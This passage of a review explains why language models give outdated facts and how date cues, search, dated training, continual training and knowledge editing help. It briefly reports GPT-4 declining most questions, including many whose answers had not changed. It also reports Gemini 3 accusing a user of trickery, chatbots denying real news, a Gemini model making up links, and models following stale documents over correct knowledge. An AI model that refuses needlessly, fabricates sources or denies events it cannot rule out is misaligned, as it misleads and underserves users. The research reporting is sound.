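Text with time markers seems to help. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the holders' names appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions, compared with 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma is only a stand-in for the text these models learned from.

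A probe could do well just by using the year in the question, because questions about 2026 concern changed facts more often than questions about 2012 do. To remove most of this advantage, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff for the main results. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, and this restriction lowered it by 0.09 on average.

They also gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, using facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. The questions alone can't explain this difference, since both models received the same ones. A plausible explanation is that the later model had read about the new coach, who was unlikely to leave soon. However, some comparisons used up to 985 questions, more than a fifth of the collection,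 so they may include facts that the probes were trained on.

If the models hold this information, it is unclear why having it doesn't make them less confident. The paper suggests that they store it without using it to choose an answer. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments that altered the internal state changed a different direction from the one the probe reads.

The method has practical limits too. Training the probe requires a list of facts that have changed since the cutoff, and anyone with such a list could look those facts up. The probe is therefore useful only if it also works on facts outside the list. In an extended test with 18 kinds of fact, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 when the researchers tested each kind with a probe trained on the other 17. Using the probe also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of most commercial models don't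 have. The probe doesn't supply the new answer, and the researchers assumed in their simulations that every lookup would return the right one. Nobody has shown that the result holds for models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Discounting by how long facts last

Zhang and Choi adjust confidence from the outside. They multiply it by the chance that the fact has lasted longer than the gap between the training date and the question:

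discounted confidence = confidence × P(duration > gap)

A version of BERT, trained on facts with known start and end dates, estimates how long a fact stays true. It takes a statement as input and gives probabilities for 13 lengths of time. For "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", it has to connect the name with basketball and use the fact that players change teams every few years.

If changes come at a constant rate, a confidence of 95% in the holder of a post with a two-year mean tenure becomes 0.95 × e^(−18/24), or about 45%, after a gap of 18 months. With the same gap, the discount varies widely between facts:

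| Fact | Average time between changes | Chance of no change in 18 months | Discounted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the UK | Very long | Near 100% | 95% |
| Ronaldo's club | 58 months | 73% | 70% |
| A post with a two-year mean tenure | 24 months | 47% | 45% |
| Al Nassr's permanent coach | 12 months | 22% | 21% |

In the test with T5, the discount brought the calibration error back down from 0.26 to 0.13. Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed would have given 0.12. Spreading the same total reduction in confidence evenly across all answers gave 0.18, so it helped to discount some facts more than others.

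The discount did not make T5's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.77, even with perfect knowledge of the changes, so the cause may lie in T5, which was wrong about most of the questions even in 2018. For a second system, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65.

The discount's accuracy depends on the estimated lifetime. Zhang and Choi's predictions were off by more than eight years on average, though over 60% fell within three years of the true duration. The predictions also didn't account for when an answer had become true, which matters for fixed terms. Suppose that in February 2025 someone asked a model with a December 2024 cutoff who the US president was. With a mean tenure of six years, the constant-rate formula gives a 3% chance of a change in two months, even though newspapers had already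 reported in December 2024 that Joe Biden would leave office on 20 January.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that different types of information on Wikipedia expire at very different rates. Category labels never expired, the facts in an article's summary box had a median lifetime of about ten years, and opening sentences had a median lifetime of 46 days. The 46-day figure probably exaggerates how quickly facts expire, because editors often reword a sentence without changing the fact in it. Even so, it would be a mistake to use a single rate for all information.

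The discount also depends on getting the gap right. If the model's knowledge of a post is really 30 months old, not 18, the 45% should be 27%. Pęzik and colleagues found that models are unreliable about their own cutoffs, so they can't be trusted to work out the gap. And if the answer was already outdated at the cutoff, because more of the training text gave the older answer than the newer one, the discount starts from a figure that was too high.

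### Do current models hedge?

A model could apply a rough discount to its own confidence if it had been trained to. The training would have to teach it to identify questions about things that change, and to account for time having passed since it was trained.

The first condition holds for many models. When Pletenev and colleagues asked 12 models whether the answers to various questions would change over time, ten did better than a random baseline. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 and the best model 0.88, against a baseline of 0.64. But the models' uncertainty, measured from their token probabilities, correlated only weakly with whether an answer could change (0.17 to 0.35 across the 11 models with such data). So a model may correctly say that teams often change coaches, and still name a coach as confidently as it would name a capital city.

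The second condition often fails. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that without a date in the prompt, chat models place the present within about a year of the end of their later training data. After fine-tuning, both OLMo 2 models gave 2023 as the current year. If a model treats its cutoff as the present, the gap is zero and the discount disappears.

Some models have been too cautious. In 2023, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4 the same 322 questions, and it declined to answer 86% of them. It declined 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Only about 8 of the roughly 43 questions it answered were in the changed group. The refusals filtered out most of the changed facts, but GPT-4 also declined about 130 questions whose answers had stayed the same over that period. Some of those answers may have changed between 2021 and 2023, which would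 justify part of the caution.

Models can give outdated answers even about changes they learned of in training. *ViAdminShift* (November 2026) tested models on Vietnamese addresses after a reform in July 2025 had merged 63 provinces into 34. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned of the reform. When the question contained no date, 14 of those 20 rarely gave the new province alone. Depending on the model, between 14% and 100% of their answers gave only the old province, with no sign that it was out of date. The old address in the question may have prompted the models to give the old province. Still, these models usually didn't mention a change that was in their training data, so we can hardly expect them to warn users about changes that weren't.

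Dhingra and colleagues found that training a model on text labeled with its date can make the model less sure about years after its training data ends, but most users can't change how their model was trained.

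## Does telling the model the date, or letting it search, fix the problem?

Telling a model the date can help it choose between answers it has already learned, while letting it search can supply an answer it never learned. Both often work, but experiments and incidents from the past year show several ways they fail.

### A test built on Vietnam's new map

*ViAdminShift* tests whether models that have learned of a change apply it in their answers. It uses Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. The reform left 11 provinces as they were and merged the other 52 into 23 new ones. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City.

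The reform makes a good test because its date is exact and official tables give the right answer for every old address. The units it left unchanged also serve as controls, which are useful because a model that puts an address in the wrong province may be using the old map or may have learned little about Vietnam. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform answered 73–91% of questions correctly when neither the province nor the ward (the smallest unit) had changed. When both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly, and 88–95% of their answers came from the old map. The control questions were somewhat easier because each one named the unit it was about.

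The main experiment used short questions such as "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in?", whose answer is now Ho Chi Minh City. Each question came in three versions:

- without a cue
- with a date after the reform ("As of" and the month and year)
- with the reform named ("After the 2025 reorganization")

A model counted as having learned the reform if it gave the new province alone for at least half of 80 such addresses when the question named the reform. The researchers set this threshold before scoring the final test. Twenty of the 67 models passed. Two more reached the threshold in runs the researchers discarded because too many answers were empty, so the true number may be higher. Naming a merger can also lead a model to guess. MiniMax-M3 went from 0% to 43% when the question named the reform but stayed below 10% when the question gave only a date,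 so it was probably guessing which neighbour had absorbed the province.

Without a cue, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the questions. The other six ranged from 24% for GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer, whose chat template already includes the date. When the question included a date, six of the 20 models gave the new province alone every time, and for 18 of the 20, answers with only the old province fell to 19% or less. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 54%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 62%. Adding a date rarely made the small base models discussed earlier give the newer name when they wrote freely.

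The 11% figure understates how well some models did. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually by naming the old province and then adding that it had merged, so a user would still learn of the change. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time, even though it had the new map and stated the current date correctly in all seven checks.

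The questions contained the old province, so the models might have been copying it. When the researchers left it out, 19 of the 20 models still gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the questions, which suggests that they recalled the old map. But the questions still named an abolished district, and someone who asks about one may want the old province, so the researchers also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, so their earlier answers had followed the question's phrasing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so phrasing explains much less of its behaviour.

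Adding a date can also make correct answers wrong. For addresses in provinces whose names survived the reform, the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 fell by 18 to 21 percentage points when the question contained a date or named the reform, because the models assigned wards to a neighbouring province. A company that adds a date to every question should also check facts that haven't changed.

### Where to put the date

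Chat apps usually put the date in the system prompt, where the user doesn't see it. *ViAdminShift* compared this with a date in the question itself, using 80 addresses without the old province. The table shows how often models gave only the old province:

| Date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 29–78% for four models |
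| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

Two further models did better than the four in the table when given a date in the system prompt and allowed reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90% of its answers, and Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96%, nearly always with the old one first.

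The last two rows differ in both wording and position. It is fairer to keep the "Today is" sentence the same and only move it from the system prompt into the question. Without reasoning, this lowered the share of old-province answers for six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Changing the wording in the system prompt from "Today is" to "As of" lowered the share for only three models, and raised it by 12 points for GPT-5.6-Terra.

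The paper suggests that a date in the system prompt may tell the model when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. That would fit the way people write, because a phrase like "as of October 2025" usually stands right next to the fact it applies to, so a model has seen many examples of how such a phrase affects the words that follow. A date in the system prompt still affects the answers, however. Opus 5.5 gave only the old province for 6% of the addresses that included it when there was no date, and for at least 80% when the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025.

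Letting the model look up the date worked no better. Six models had access to a tool that returned the current date but were not told to use it. With reasoning off, five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and answered with the old province every time. When the tool's result was supplied in advance, or the date was given earlier in the conversation, the models still gave only the old province in 69–99% of answers.

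These date tests cover only one reform, in one language, with questions built from templates. The researchers designed them after seeing the main results and ran most of them only once. When they repeated some runs, the rates varied by up to 10 percentage points, and adding "you are a helpful assistant" changed individual results by up to 45 points. Small differences between models therefore mean little. For GPT-6, the "As of" question lowered the share of old-province answers by 74 points compared with the date in the system prompt, and by 76 points in a repeat with 300 addresses, so that effect is much harder to dismiss.

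Telling the model the date may also have side effects. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores by up to 14 points on benchmarks whose answers don't depend on time.

### What developers write in system prompts

Willison notes that almost every provider's system prompt includes the current date. Developers may add more. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, published in Anthropic's *System prompts*, gives the date and a reliable cutoff of January 2025, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from today. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give the latest answer it has, warn that it may have changed and suggest turning on web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff.

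The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same cutoff, is written for use with search. It tells the model to search for current events without asking permission, and to be especially careful about deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. A footballer's transfer arguably counts as an appointment, but the model may not treat a question about his club as a question about news.

*ViAdminShift* tested a bare date, so its results don't show how well these longer instructions work. The current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* covers only some chats with search turned off. The company doesn't publish the prompts for chats with search on, so outsiders can't see what it now tells its models about when to search. None of these prompts apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so developers who build on it have to supply the date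 themselves.

Some prompts also include individual facts. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the Opus 4.6 prompt included the fact that Donald Trump was the current US president. Willison explains that without that line, the model would incorrectly answer that he was not, because its training text ended too early and contained many reports that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff was January 2026.

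The notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt has a similar purpose. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the model's cutoff was May 2026, only weeks before the June events. As Willison quotes it, the notice tells the model to confirm that the suspension happened and to check for newer information if it can search.

That last instruction is sensible, because a system prompt can become outdated too. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, Anthropic lists Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 among its most recent models, but their successors arrived the same month. A developer can correct a prompt in minutes, much faster than retraining a model, but someone has to notice the error first.

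### Two denials

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. It rejected Karpathy's evidence and accused him of trickery, but accepted the date once it could search.

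The fix changed only what the model could read, not its weights. Users on Google's developer forum had described the same contrast in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. They reported that the Gemini app gave the right date, while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, placed the present in May 2024. A reply attributes the difference to the tools the app gives the model.

The second case is more serious because the chatbots could have searched. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had done so. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is marketed as a search tool, also rejected the premise and suggested the claim came from misinformation. Marcus,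 in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, so there must have been enough news online to answer the question.

No model can justify such a denial from its weights alone, because the weights can't show whether an event happened after the cutoff. A closed-book model can reasonably answer that it has no record of the event, or that the event would have seemed unlikely at the time of its cutoff, but it needs newer information to say that the event didn't happen. The instruction in the Haiku 4.5 prompt to neither confirm nor deny later events is consistent with this.

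### Step one: deciding to search

A system that answers with the help of search has to decide whether to search, find a page that is still current, and choose between that page and what the model learned in training. If a fact changed after the training cutoff, all three steps have to go right. Suppose a system searches for 90% of questions about such facts, finds a current page in 90% of those searches, and follows a current page 98% of the time. It then answers 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 79%, of the questions correctly.

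The Maduro case appears to be a failure of the first step. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) gives September 2024 as the cutoff of the ChatGPT version that WIRED used. Two days after the attack, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

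Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated systems decide when to search based on the wording and context of the prompt, and companies don't disclose exactly how. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so the model spent less computation on it and may have relied on old data. Such a system can flag real news by mistake, because real news is sometimes as surprising as a hoax.

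A plain question about an ordinary fact poses the opposite difficulty, because nothing in it suggests recent news. "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" is worded the same whether or not he transferred that year. As the previous section showed, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether such a fact has changed, and the probe that did better needs access to the model's internal state.

### Step two: finding a current page

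Old pages stay online and often match a question as well as new ones do. A search for Ronaldo's club can return a match report from 2014, which may be more detailed than one from last week. A search engine that ranks pages only by how well they match the question may then put the older report first.

Searching can also cause a system to use a past date instead of the current one. *ViAdminShift* cites RT-QA, a 2026 Chinese benchmark based on live websites, in which search agents shifted to the past dates on pages they found, even though their system prompt gave the current time. An agent that finds an article from March and then searches for what was true in March can end up with an answer that is consistent and well sourced but outdated.

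Ranking documents by recency as well as relevance helps somewhat. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave a system one up-to-date document and two outdated ones for each question. With this ranking, the share of right answers that the documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for two models on questions about medicine and law. The gain nearly disappeared when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Many web pages show the date of their last edit, which may be recent even if nobody has checked the facts for years.

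### Step three: choosing between page and memory

The main experiment by Ahmed and colleagues asked what happens when a model that already knows the right answer reads an outdated page. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, of which 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In law, for instance, the US Supreme Court ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies in 2024. For each case, they wrote a question and prepared two short documents from official sources, one with the old answer and one with the new. The test then had three steps:

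1. Ask the model without a document, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Ask again with the outdated document in the prompt.
3. Count the share of answers that are no longer correct, which the paper calls the poisoning rate.

With a neutral label ("Retrieved documentation from" and the year) and no further instruction, the outdated document overturned 30% of the right answers of Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those of Qwen2.5-7B on the medical questions. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The results with that instruction varied widely between subjects:

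| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine.

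The figures in the table come from a harsh prompt, however, which called the outdated document the "most current" documentation available and told the model to trust it over its own knowledge. A person who obeyed that instruction would give the outdated answer too. Once the instruction was there, the false label made no detectable difference, so most of the harm came from the instruction. The 30% and 37% are better estimates of what happens when a system just gives a small model an old page. Even then, the "document" was a single sentence with a year, and a real page would contain more clues to its age.

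By contrast, when given up-to-date documents, each of the six open models tested correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The models followed whatever they read, so whether a page helps or harms their answers depends on whether it is current.

These figures allow a rough calculation of when search is worth the risk. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly from memory, P the poisoning rate and c the share of searches that return a current page. Suppose that a current page always leads to the right answer and that an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer. Then

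accuracy with search = c + (1 − c) · a · (1 − P)

This exceeds a, the accuracy from memory, if c is greater than a · P/(1 − a · (1 − P)):

| Case | a | P | Search helps if current pages exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no instruction | 64% | 30% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow the document | 64% | 66% | 54% |
| A model like GPT-5.5 in medicine | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| Any model, fact changed after the cutoff | 0% | Undefined | 0% |

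The last row gives the strongest case for search. If the model never learned the new answer, an outdated page does no harm, and even occasional current pages help. The third row shows the risk for a model that already knows most of the answers. Bad pages can make many of its correct answers wrong, so it would do better to search only where its own knowledge is likely to be old.

### Would a date on the page help?

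Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell from dates when a document no longer applies. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. On the earlier date the document was still valid, and on the later one it wasn't. They subtracted the share of old answers on the later date from the share on the earlier one. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score 0:

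| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The large models could compare dates almost perfectly once the prompt stated when the old advice had ended. The low scores in the first column are harder to interpret, because the dates of a document and a question don't reveal whether the rule changed in between. A model could reason well and still have no way to know. Either way, a page that gives an end date is much more useful than one that gives only a publication date. For example, a table of Ronaldo's career that lists "Manchester United, 2021–2022" shows that he left in 2022, which a model couldn't learn from a September 2021 article about his return to the club.

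Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes used a document in their answer even after identifying it as outdated or doubtful. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

Real searches usually return several pages, and a new page next to an old one may prevent much of the harm the old one would cause. *ViAdminShift* tested this with passages from before and after the reform. When the seven small models were given both, 14–30% of their answers were outdated, compared with 2–19% when they were given only the new passage. Adding the date to each passage lowered the share of outdated answers by at most 4 points. Five models that had learned of the reform gave outdated answers 0–5% of the time, but they were also larger or came from other developers, so their knowledge of the reform may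 not explain the lower rate.

The kind of page also mattered. When the new information came from a Wikipedia excerpt and the old information from a short, clearly worded template, the small models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of the questions, and the other five models to 1–16%. A model can use an old page instead of a newer one because the old page answers the question more directly.

### Has default search solved the problem?

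Search has arguably largely fixed the problem. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a consultant's comparison from September, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok all offered web search to free users. According to its help pages, ChatGPT searches without being told to when someone asks about something current. Models given a current page follow it almost every time, and the strongest ones cope well with a mixture of old and new passages. Someone who now asks a chatbot for the score of yesterday's match will probably get the right answer.

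Search may help less with questions that don't sound like news. The *ViAdminShift* models answered without search, and a question about an old address gave most of them no sign that anything had changed. If a chatbot relies on such signs to decide when to search, it may not search for this question. According to Vonk, Claude users also had to switch search on for each conversation, so a user who didn't know this would get an answer from memory.

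A correct page on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims, even after it had published articles about them. Any of the three steps could have failed in these cases.

Many systems built on the same models have no search, or don't use it for the task they are given. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes asking a Gemini model to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add references, made up the links and wrote that 2026 was still in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user several current links. This is one person's report, but it matches the difference described earlier between the app and AI Studio.

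Users can avoid some of these failures by explicitly requesting a search and putting the date where *ViAdminShift* found it most effective, as in "Search the web: as of December 2026, which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?" The search can still return an old page, so the source's date is worth checking.

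## Can a model be trained so that its facts stay current?

Search gives a model newer text to read but leaves its weights as they were. Developers can also change the weights, and there are four main ways to do it:

| Approach | What it changes | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated training | Which answer the model links to which date | Finding a date for each training text | The model still has no new answers for later dates |
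| Continued training | All the weights, in small steps | A share of the full training cost at each update | The model forgets old material, or holds on to too much of it |
| Knowledge editing | A few weight matrices, to replace one answer | Seconds per fact, plus a list of the changed facts | Linked facts stay old, and unrelated facts change |
| Full retraining | Everything | The whole training cost | Facts start to expire again at the new cutoff |

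### Training on text with dates

Dhingra and colleagues tried to remedy the averaging effect by writing the date in front of each training text. They trained Google's T5 further on news from 2010 to 2018, using a million articles from each year. The model had to fill in missing names and dates, and each example began with a prefix such as "year: 2018". For comparison, they trained one model on the same news without the prefix, and nine separate models on one year each.

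The TempLAMA test uses facts from Wikidata. It covers nine kinds of fact, such as a player's team or a club's head coach, and includes the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each kind. Each subject has a separate query for every year from 2010 to 2020 for which Wikidata records an answer, for a total of 50,310 queries. Answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

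| Model | F1 on 2010–2018 | F1 on 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without the news training | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| News without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| News with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model trained without dates often gave the most newsworthy name from the whole period. It named Theresa May as the head of the UK government in 2011 and Zinedine Zidane as Real Madrid's coach in 2015, while the model trained with dates correctly named David Cameron and Carlo Ancelotti. The date prefix made no real difference to the smallest T5, but it raised the overall score of the largest, which has 11 billion parameters, from 28.4 to 30.5.

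The dated model did better on 2019–2020 because it was better at carrying forward answers that hadn't changed, and the test contains many of those. *Remember This Event That Year?* (Beniwal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of TempLAMA's facts that stay constant at 70.69%. According to Dhingra and colleagues, none of the models could predict an answer that changed after the training period. In one published example that looks like an exception, the dated model placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party in 2019, but it may have learned this from T5's original training text, which came from April 2019.

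The dates also affected confidence. Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 queries about future years, whose answers should change often, rarely or never. The T5 without the news training had low entropy on all of them, however far ahead the year was, so it stayed confident while its answers went out of date. Both models trained on the full range of news were less confident for later years, and least confident about the facts that change most often. The model trained with dates had nearly flat entropy on the stable facts until 2022, after which it began to rise, even though a fact such as a landmark's location is no less certain in 2025. In a separate test on answers that had been right in 2018, the dated model's confidence fell fastest for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020.

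The discount for a fact's lifetime is meant to add roughly this behaviour from outside the model. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers chose the 86 queries themselves and entropy also depends on how many answers a question could have.

A publication date is only a rough guide to when a sentence is true, because news articles also describe the past. But only about 4% of the sentences in the news collection mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so the prefix provides the only date for most of the rest.

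Two later projects separate the periods completely. *DatedGPT* (2026) consists of 12 models trained from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The cutoffs are meant to keep a model from using knowledge of later events when its forecasts are tested on past data. For *TiMoE* (2025), Faro, Fan and colleagues trained six small models on two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question about 2018, the system excludes every model trained on later text. Developers can update the system by adding a model trained on the newest slice and leaving the others unchanged, so the older models lose no knowledge.

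However, combining the models can bring the averaging effect back. Suppose each of the six models answers with the club where Ronaldo spent most of the two years it covers. For a question about 2024, a simple average gives Real Madrid 50% and Al Nassr 17%. A system that learns how much weight to give each model can avoid this, and the two versions that learn these weights did best in the project's own test of 10,063 dated questions. They beat ordinary models with 3 billion parameters by about 3%. On general tasks, the better of the two averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text at once.

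### Moving the default year

If a model has already learned the newer answer, developers can try to make it give that answer by default. *Set the Clock* tested this on LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022. The test questions came from Wikipedia tables, and each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. By default, the largest model's answers best matched those for 2019.

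The researchers tried three remedies: putting the year and a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on answers for 2022, and fine-tuning it to give the latest answer it seemed to know for each question. For the second, they chose 5,000 training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, so that training would change which answer it preferred without teaching it new facts.

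| LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters | F1 against 2022 answers | F1 against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to the latest known answer | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the score by 62% and worked on questions without a date, so users wouldn't have to supply one. The last column barely changed, which suggests that the model had gained few new facts. Even after fine-tuning, the score for 2022 was only half the score for the best-matching year, so many answers were still out of date.

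Another advantage of the third method is that it trains the model to begin its answer with the year of its latest knowledge about the question. A user who read "Based on my latest knowledge from 2021" would at least know that Ronaldo might have moved.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift a model's default answers to an earlier year. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2 on Natural Questions, an older set of questions and answers, its answers shifted towards 2017. They suspect this happened because much of the set dates from around then. Developers who fine-tune a new model on old answers may therefore undo part of the benefit of its newer training text.

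A successor, *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), adjusts the model's internal state while it answers, without changing its weights. It reports results similar to those of fine-tuning on three sizes of LLaMA2, with less preparation and computing. With either method, the target year has to be one the model has read about, and someone has to change it again when newer text becomes available.

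### Continuing training on new text

Developers can also keep training an existing model as new text arrives. Each training step lowers the loss on the text in that step. If all of that text is new, the step can worsen predictions about older subjects that depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old text in with the new.

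Replay can keep outdated answers alive too. In the invented example from earlier, 60% of the old sentences about Ronaldo's club name Real Madrid and 15% name Al Nassr. Suppose that all the new sentences name Al Nassr, that Ronaldo is equally common in old and new text, and that a share α of the training examples is new. If training fits the mixture perfectly, the model's probabilities become

Al Nassr = α + 0.15 · (1 − α)

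Real Madrid = 0.60 · (1 − α)

When half the text is new, Al Nassr leads Real Madrid by 57.5% to 30%, but when only 20% is new, Real Madrid still leads by 48% to 32%. The new answer overtakes the old one when the share of new text, α, passes 31%. Labeling the text with dates would remove the conflict, because the model could then give different answers for "year: 2014" and "year: 2026".

Dhingra and colleagues found a similar benefit when they updated their models with news from 2019. Training on the new articles alone made the models forget older facts. They then mixed new and old articles in different proportions. The undated model learned about 2019 but got worse on 2010–2018 at every proportion they tried, while the dated model lost very little until new articles made up more than 60% of the mix. With half new articles, 10,000 extra steps for this single yearly update brought the dated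 model to the same performance as one trained for 300,000 steps on all the years.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested many more updates in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. They compared these with a series of seven models retrained from scratch, about one for every two years of data, which took 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The best continually updated model used 440 billion tokens, about 38% as many. Half of the text in each of its updates was old, and the training steps got smaller with each update. On general web text, this model nearly matched the retrained series on older months and did better on current ones.

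The continued model was trained on more text than any single retrained model, which complicates the comparison. With 220 billion tokens in total, the same recipe did worse than the retrained series on both older and current months.

The right amount of replay also depended on the subject. The table shows each method's log loss on test text, minus the loss of the model retrained on everything up to July 2024. A negative number means the method did better than the retrained model. The first two methods use the same learning-rate schedule to isolate the effect of replay.

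| Test text | New text only | Half old text | Retrained about every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
| Web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Current Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Current documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
| Current answers about mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.028 |

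Replay prevented most of the forgetting on old web pages and helped with mathematics, where old explanations remain correct. It hurt performance on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on the documentation for PyTorch, a software library that first came out in 2016, because earlier text can't help a model predict that documentation. Recent text is also more useful for football transfers, but a model still needs to remember who won the 2014 World Cup.

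Models that forgot old web pages didn't always forget facts. On names in Wikipedia passages that had changed, training on new text alone scored about as well as replay (0.026 against 0.029). Old facts often reappear in new crawls, so the model keeps training on them. Li and colleagues removed duplicate pages only within each month, partly because removing them across months might delete an updated page on which only a few facts had changed. They measured loss, not the accuracy of answers, so the study doesn't show how often the models would name a current club first.

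### Editing one fact at a time

A knowledge editor is an algorithm that changes one stored answer without further training on large amounts of text. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the example of Lionel Messi (subject), his team (relation) and Inter Miami (object).

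ROME and MEMIT, two well-known editors, change weight matrices inside the network. We can treat such a matrix W as a lookup table. Its input is a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject, and its output Wk is the value that later layers use to produce the answer. In the simplest version, an edit has three steps:

1. Run "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" through the model and record the key k.
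2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Al Nassr".
3. Add Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk) to W.

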